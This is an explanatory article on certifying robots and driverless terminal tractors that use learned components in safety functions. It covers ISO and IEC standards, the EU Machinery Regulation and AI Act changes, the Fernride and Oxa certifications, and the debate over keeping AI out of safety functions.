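The last column is the same in every row and is the easiest to overlook. People who build a detector know what it responds to and may unintentionally choose faults it detects easily. Thirty faults chosen by another team and kept secret until the day of the test would probably be more convincing evidence than 300 chosen by the detector's designers.

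## Certifying the physical robot

Before selling a robot in Europe, the manufacturer must declare that it meets the legal safety requirements and put a CE mark on it. For some machines, an independent body must first examine the evidence. Examiners use standards written for switches, motors and conventional software, which are hard to apply to a learned uncertainty estimate. Both the standards and the law are changing to account for learned components.

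### What an examiner checks

The examination begins with the hazard analysis. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* summarises the order for dealing with hazards in ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk. Engineers first try to design the hazard out, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. For the warehouse robot, a low top speed belongs to the first step, the safety scanner to the second, and a sign asking staff to keep loads inside the racks to the third. An examiner will ask why a manufacturer chose a warning if a lower speed would have worked.

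The rest of the examination might look like this:

| Subject | What the examiner might do with the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Safety functions | Check that each one has a measurable description, such as "stop before touching a person in the path" |
| Hardware faults | Disconnect one of the scanner's two output wires while the robot is moving, and check that it still stops |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Expose the running robot to strong radio signals and static discharges, and check that the safety functions keep working or stop the robot |
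| Cybersecurity | Try to change the protective field or the alarm threshold over the wireless network |
| Later changes | Compare the installed software with the assessed version, and review how the manufacturer will approve the next one |

Some of these checks are harder when a safety function depends on a camera. If interference cuts off the scanner's signal, the robot stops, because the brakes stay released only while the signal is present. Interference on a camera cable may only make the image noisy, and the camera model will still process it. An attacker could also change the alarm threshold and in effect switch off the self-assessment without causing a fault in any part.

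### Failure rates and performance levels

ISO 13849 grades each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously. The last column applies the highest rate in each band to the warehouse fleet, whose 20 robots work a combined 40,000 hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Shortest average time between failures in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 3 months |
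| b | 3 to 10 | 2.5 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 8 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 25 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 250 years |

To find the level a function needs, the manufacturer judges whether the injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed to the danger, and whether they can usually get out of the way. For a robot that could run over someone's foot, all three answers might be yes, which gives level d. If people could not get out of the way, the function would need level e. A falling load could also cause a serious injury. People are rarely under a load but have little chance of escaping if it falls, which also gives level d. On these judgements, SICK's 3D camera, certified to level c, could not cover the overhanging load by itself.

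The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. Suppose the scanner has 0.08 dangerous failures per million hours, the safety controller 0.02 and the braking system 0.4. The total is 0.5, which is within level d. A better scanner would hardly change the total, because the brakes account for most of it.

Level d usually requires two channels that check each other. A single part that fails dangerously once in 30 years of continuous operation has a dangerous failure rate of 3.8 per million hours, which only meets level b. Two such parts can reach level d if each can stop the robot and the controller detects when one has failed. This calculation assumes that the two channels don't fail together, so ISO 13849 also requires the design to score at least 65 out of 100 on a checklist of precautions against shared causes of failure, such as routing the cables separately.

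### ISO 3691-4 and driverless trucks

ISO 3691-4, whose current edition dates from 2023, applies these levels to driverless industrial trucks, including the warehouse robot. It requires level d for person detection and braking, and describes how to test both. Testers put two cylinders in the truck's path. One is 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long and lies on the floor like a fallen person. The other is 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm tall and stands upright like a leg.

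Neither cylinder tests for hazards above the scanner's plane, so the warehouse robot's manufacturer has to address them in the hazard analysis.

The standard also sets conditions for the building. The truck's path should normally have half a metre of free space on each side, up to a height of 2.1 metres, so that a person can stand clear. Without this clearance, the site needs a marked hazard zone with further precautions. A load that sticks out into the aisle reduces the free space, so the warehouse operator is partly responsible for keeping the racks tidy. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, assumes that technical and organisational measures can prevent harm more fully on restricted company sites than on public roads.

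### Why a learned estimate fits badly

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone* explains that functional safety standards apply their numerical failure-rate targets only to random hardware faults. They treat every software fault as a design error, which engineers are supposed to prevent by following prescribed development methods. These methods were chosen for explicit programs, and the standards don't measure how effective they are, so nobody can say what an equally effective list for a neural network would contain.

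An examiner who counted only broken parts would record no failure even if the warehouse robot missed the same overhanging load every sunny afternoon.

Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues stress in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (2026) that a learned component has no specification linking each input to a correct output. Engineers can specify that a scanner must respond within a fixed time when a 70 mm cylinder enters its field, but they can't write down every pattern of pixels that shows an overhanging load. Two of the paper's four authors work for ifm electronic, a sensor manufacturer.

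An uncertainty estimate is even harder to specify. A person can mark the load in an image, but there is no correct uncertainty to mark. If the robot estimates a 5 percent chance of error and turns out to be wrong, the estimate may still have been reasonable. An examiner can check such estimates only over many cases, and the result depends on which cases are used.

Error rates are a further obstacle. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone* compares learned classifiers, which typically get one in 10 to one in 1,000 cases wrong, with the strictest level in the standard IEC 61508, which allows a safety function to fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. Driverless trucks don't need the strictest level, so this comparison somewhat overstates the gap. The IEC 61508 level closest to performance level d allows one failure in 100 to one in 1,000, which a good classifier could meet.

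However, those limits apply only to functions needed at most once a year. A robot needs to detect people many times a day, so the hourly limits apply. If the warehouse robot met one person an hour and examiners counted missed detections as failures, level d would require a miss rate below one in a million.

Standard test objects may be a poor test of neural networks. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a black cylinder that a sensor must detect. A network could simply learn to recognise the cylinder, and the test would then reveal very little about whether it detects people. The researchers suggest that certification bodies build their own representative datasets and keep them secret from developers. They also suggest supervising projects during development and starting with small networks that examiners can understand. Secret datasets seem the most useful, because examiners don't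 need to understand the network to use them. But someone would have to collect new ones regularly, and small manufacturers may struggle with the cost.

Locherer and colleagues also favour an assurance case as the main evidence, because it can set out why the chosen methods are enough for a particular machine. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act requires an assurance case. They found that notified bodies, the independent organisations that EU governments authorise to assess products, had not yet accepted any detailed method for assessing AI.

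### Standards that allow for uncertainty

IEC TS 62998 comes closest to allowing for a machine's self-assessment. The specification, whose first part appeared in 2019, covers sensors that protect people. These sensors can report their confidence along with their measurements, and the safety controller can respond to both.

Suppose the warehouse robot's distance sensor is accurate to within 0.1 metres in clean air and 0.5 metres in heavy dust. The robot needs 1.35 metres to stop from full speed, so the controller would have to brake at a reported distance of 1.45 metres in clean air and 1.85 metres in dust.

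The manufacturer has to show that the reported confidence is correct under the conditions the manufacturer claims. For a laser, engineers can fill a chamber with measured amounts of dust and compare the readings with the true distance. A camera model's errors also depend on the shape, colour and arrangement of everything in view, so there is no comparable list of conditions to test. A third part of IEC TS 62998, published in 2023, covers sensor technologies and algorithms but doesn't solve this problem. The specification therefore suits a laser's estimate of measurement noise much better than a neural network's estimate of its epistemic uncertainty.

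ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, deals with AI directly and sorts uses of AI by their connection to a safety function. The warehouse robot examples are only illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It is part of a safety function in the machine | The manufacturer relies on the camera model to brake for overhanging loads |
| B | Engineers use it to develop a safety function | A model suggests test scenes for the scanner's software |
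| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The planner often drives close to people, so the scanner has to stop the robot more often |
| D | It is outside the safety function and separation keeps it from having any effect | A separate computer uses camera images to choose the order of deliveries |

The level of a self-assessment depends on how it is used. If it only makes the robot more cautious than the protective layer requires, the manufacturer can argue for level C or D. If the manufacturer uses it to justify a higher speed, it belongs to level A, and the examiner will demand much more evidence.

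The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. They leave gaps for Class II, which engineers can close with additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. A small decision tree might be in Class I, while a large vision model that nobody can fully explain would be in Class II at best.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives advice but contains no requirements. Its committee began work on a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Neither document type has the legal effect of a harmonised standard, which EU law accepts as evidence that a machine meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Locherer and colleagues point out that the lack of harmonised standards makes certifying AI harder.

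### The EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers driverless trucks and most mobile robots. It excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's road-vehicle approval rules, so a driverless car needs a different approval.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six higher-risk categories that a third party must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The next covers machines with such systems built in, so a manufacturer can't avoid the assessment by making its own component.

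The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Locherer and colleagues point out that it could mean any software that developed through training, or only software that keeps learning after the machine is sold. The difference matters for the warehouse robot, because its camera model doesn't change in use. Paul Newman, the founder of the self-driving software company Oxa, takes the broad view. In *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (2026), Browning reports him as saying that manufacturers can no longer self-certify machines that rely on machine learning for safety functions.

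The narrow reading fits the word "evolving" better, but the law's purpose supports the broad one. The European Union can list a category if it poses a serious risk and, for example, lacks suitable standards or uses technology that existing methods can't assess with confidence. Both problems apply to a fixed neural network as much as to one that keeps learning. A cautious manufacturer will probably go to a notified body under either reading.

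Adaptive alarm thresholds may need third-party assessment even under the narrow reading, because updating the threshold after every prediction changes the robot's behaviour in use. A manufacturer could argue, however, that the update formula is too simple to count as machine learning. A fixed threshold is much easier to certify, because the examiner can test the value the robot will use.

The rule covers self-assessment only if it counts as a safety function, which the regulation defines as a function that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A self-assessment that slows the robot near a suspected overhanging load could meet this definition even if it only adds caution. The manufacturer could argue that the risk was already acceptable without it, but would have to show that. Under the regulation, software can also be a safety component, so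 a company that sold a novelty detector as a safety add-on for other makers' robots might need a certificate for the software alone.

Locherer and colleagues describe three routes through a notified body:

- The body examines a sample of the product, and the manufacturer then checks that production matches it.
- The body assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system.
- The body examines each individual machine.

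The first suits a robot in series production. The second may suit a company that updates its software often, because the body approves the company's process for checking each change, though the body may then look less closely at any particular model. The last suits a single machine built for one site.

Later changes to the robot can also alter who is legally responsible for it. The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk, requiring certain new protective measures. If a warehouse operator retrained the camera model and the robot then needed an extra scanner connected to its safety controller, the operator could take on the manufacturer's legal duties. An update the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, but the manufacturer must still keep the machine compliant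 and tell the notified body about changes that could affect the certificate.

The regulation's safety requirements, in Annex III, come close to requiring some self-assessment. An autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that alerts a person to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. The annex doesn't set a miss rate for those alerts. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The warehouse robot's records could help investigators find out whether an alarm went off before an accident.

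### What changed in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally applied alongside the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer with a learned safety component would have had to meet both sets of requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on 24 July 2026, changed this.

According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European rules on workplace safety, the amendment moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems then no longer apply directly to machinery, and in principle the manufacturer needs only one conformity assessment. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this change came at short notice and remained contentious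 for a long time.

The obligations are meant to return through the Machinery Regulation. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III, covering matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, and monitoring and incident reporting after sale. The requirements should apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act as evidence that they comply with the Machinery Regulation.

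For about 18 months from January 2027, notified bodies will therefore assess learned safety functions without the full set of AI requirements. The amendment is only one cause of this gap, since KAN gives the same August 2028 date for the AI Act's own rules on AI built into products. A company that certifies a robot in 2027 would be wise to collect the data records and monitoring results that the later rules are likely to require.

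### Fernride's terminal tractor

Terminal tractors pull trailers around ports and logistics yards. The Munich company Fernride and the Oxford company Oxa both make driverless versions. Both went to TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, for assessments that covered different things.

FERNRIDE (2024) announced in November 2024 that its safety and security concept had passed TÜV SÜD's evaluation. The examiners reviewed the hazard and risk analyses, the safety concept, the specifications of the safety functions and the plan for validating them. They found the concept robust and identified further steps. The company described this as the first stage towards certification.

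On 10 July 2025, FERNRIDE (2025) announced the "successful certification" of its safety concept and system design under the old Machinery Directive. It said the certificate confirmed that its vehicle, sensors, computers and software met EU standards. The company also described the certificate as a step towards CE compliance, so the process was not finished. The Estonian transport authority had also approved the system, and the company began moving to driverless operation at a terminal near Tallinn.

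The testing company's own account, published 18 days later, is more restrained. TÜV SÜD (2025) said it had assessed the integrated safety and cybersecurity concept. The assessment included a complete hazard analysis and an evaluation of the functional safety concept under ISO 13849, and it took into account cybersecurity standards such as IEC 62443. The company called this a key intermediate step, with CE marking still to come, and said the first driverless test runs under real conditions were being prepared.

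Fernride's chief executive, Hendrik Kramer, went further in Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification*, claiming that the company had proved its system safe. That claim is too strong for an assessment at this stage, because a sound concept can still fail through how engineers build it or conditions that only appear at the port.

Kramer said the company listed about 5,000 potential risks and built ten safety functions to deal with them. One, the "hazard zone monitor", detects objects in front of the tractor and reduces its speed. Kramer also said that tests in the field and at test sites had shown statistically that the system was reliable, and that a third party had audited the work. These accounts don't include the statistics or the performance level of any function. It is also unclear from them whether the hazard zone monitor uses a learned model, or whether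 the tractor slows down when its perception is uncertain.

### Oxa's terminal tractor

Oxa's certificate, reported on 9 December 2026, covers a finished tractor model under the new Machinery Regulation. Browning reports that TÜV SÜD assessed the tractor's perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity. The examiners also assessed how the tractor uses AI in its safety functions and how its software and data are protected against corruption. According to Browning, TÜV SÜD calls the tractor the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions. Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) attributes the same claim to Oxa.

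| | Fernride, 2025 | Oxa, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Machinery Directive of 2006 | Machinery Regulation of 2023 |
| Subject of the assessment | Safety and cybersecurity concept, system design | One tractor model, including AI for perception and collision avoidance |
| Position in the process | Intermediate step before CE marking | Certified, with sales under the new rules from 20 January 2027 |
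| Performance levels or miss rates in the public accounts | None | None |
| Role of self-assessed uncertainty in the public accounts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Oxa certificate is a much more important precedent for learned components because it shows that at least one established certification company will accept AI in a safety function. But we can't tell from the public accounts what persuaded the examiners. The AI might have to detect every hazard by itself, or a conventional sensor might catch most of what it misses. Both designs could be described as "AI performs safety functions", but they would need very different evidence.

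The accounts also leave out the tractor's permitted speed, weather and surroundings. Business Quarter reports that the tractor's system, Oxa NexSys, includes tools for checking new software before release, but does not specify which updates would need TÜV SÜD's approval. Oxa takes responsibility for the complete vehicle as its manufacturer, but Business Quarter notes that operators still have to assess the risks at their own sites.

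The first certified tractors are going to Dubai, outside the EU, where an Oxa joint venture will use them in working ports. If Oxa published how often the tractors miss an obstacle, brake unnecessarily or ask for help there, other engineers could judge whether the approach works. For now, the certificate is evidence that certification is possible, but not that any part of a safety case can rely on a robot's estimate of its own uncertainty.

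### Should AI perform safety functions?

Safety specialists disagree about whether certifiers should allow this. In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), Michael Bearman accepts that AI can make warehouses more efficient and productive, but wants safety kept separate from it.

The main argument for separation is that examiners can test a simple protective layer thoroughly but can't yet do the same for a neural network. Separation also leaves developers free to update the AI, because a worse camera model can't disable the scanner. Embotech, which also makes driverless terminal tractors, uses this design. EVMagz reports that Embotech's tractor combines AI for driving with "a deterministic safety path that safeguards the AI". TÜV SÜD certified this tractor too, which is already in use at a container terminal in Rotterdam.

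Conventional sensors are also improving. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) reports on a sensor that might help with hazards above the plane a laser scans. A warehouse that can buy such a sensor has less reason to rely on an AI camera model, which an examiner would have to accept.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone*, by contrast, argues that banning AI from safety functions could keep safer machines off the market. Simple protective devices respond the same way to very different situations. A mobile robot makes an emergency stop when it could have steered round the person. A robot arm that can't detect people has to move slowly all the time, while one that reliably detected them could slow down only when someone was near.

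This argument is stronger for large outdoor vehicles. A terminal tractor that drives at 25 kilometres an hour, takes 0.4 seconds to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 11 metres to stop. If its certified outdoor scanner detected people only within 4 metres, the tractor would have to stay below 14 kilometres an hour. A camera and lidar system could detect people much further away, but interpreting its data usually requires a learned model.

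In *Industrial Mobile Autonomy is Inevitable*, Newman argues that a manufacturer can show such a system to be safe by considering the task, vehicle, AI, software, computers and sensors together. This is reasonable because the task and vehicle can limit what the AI has to do. Newman calls the resulting arguments "watertight and provable", but the essay doesn't set any of them out.

Both sides would keep the camera model in the warehouse robot, but they disagree about which other protections the manufacturer can then leave out. Suppose the robot would hit an overhanging load once in 100 hours without any protection. Barriers on the racks that hold back 99 percent of loads would reduce this to once in 10,000 hours, while a camera model that misses 5 percent of loads would, on its own, reduce it only to once in 2,000 hours. Using both would reduce it to once in 200,000 hours if their failures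 were independent. The manufacturer would gain a lot by adding the camera model to the barriers, but replacing the barriers with it would make these collisions five times as frequent.

The case for keeping AI out of safety functions therefore seems stronger in a warehouse, where barriers, certified sensors and low speeds are all available, than in a port, where nobody can put a barrier around every hazard and slow tractors delay the ships. Even in a port, the operator can fence off part of the yard and keep people out while the tractors are working. A manufacturer who wants AI to count as a safety measure should first have to show why such fencing isn't practical.
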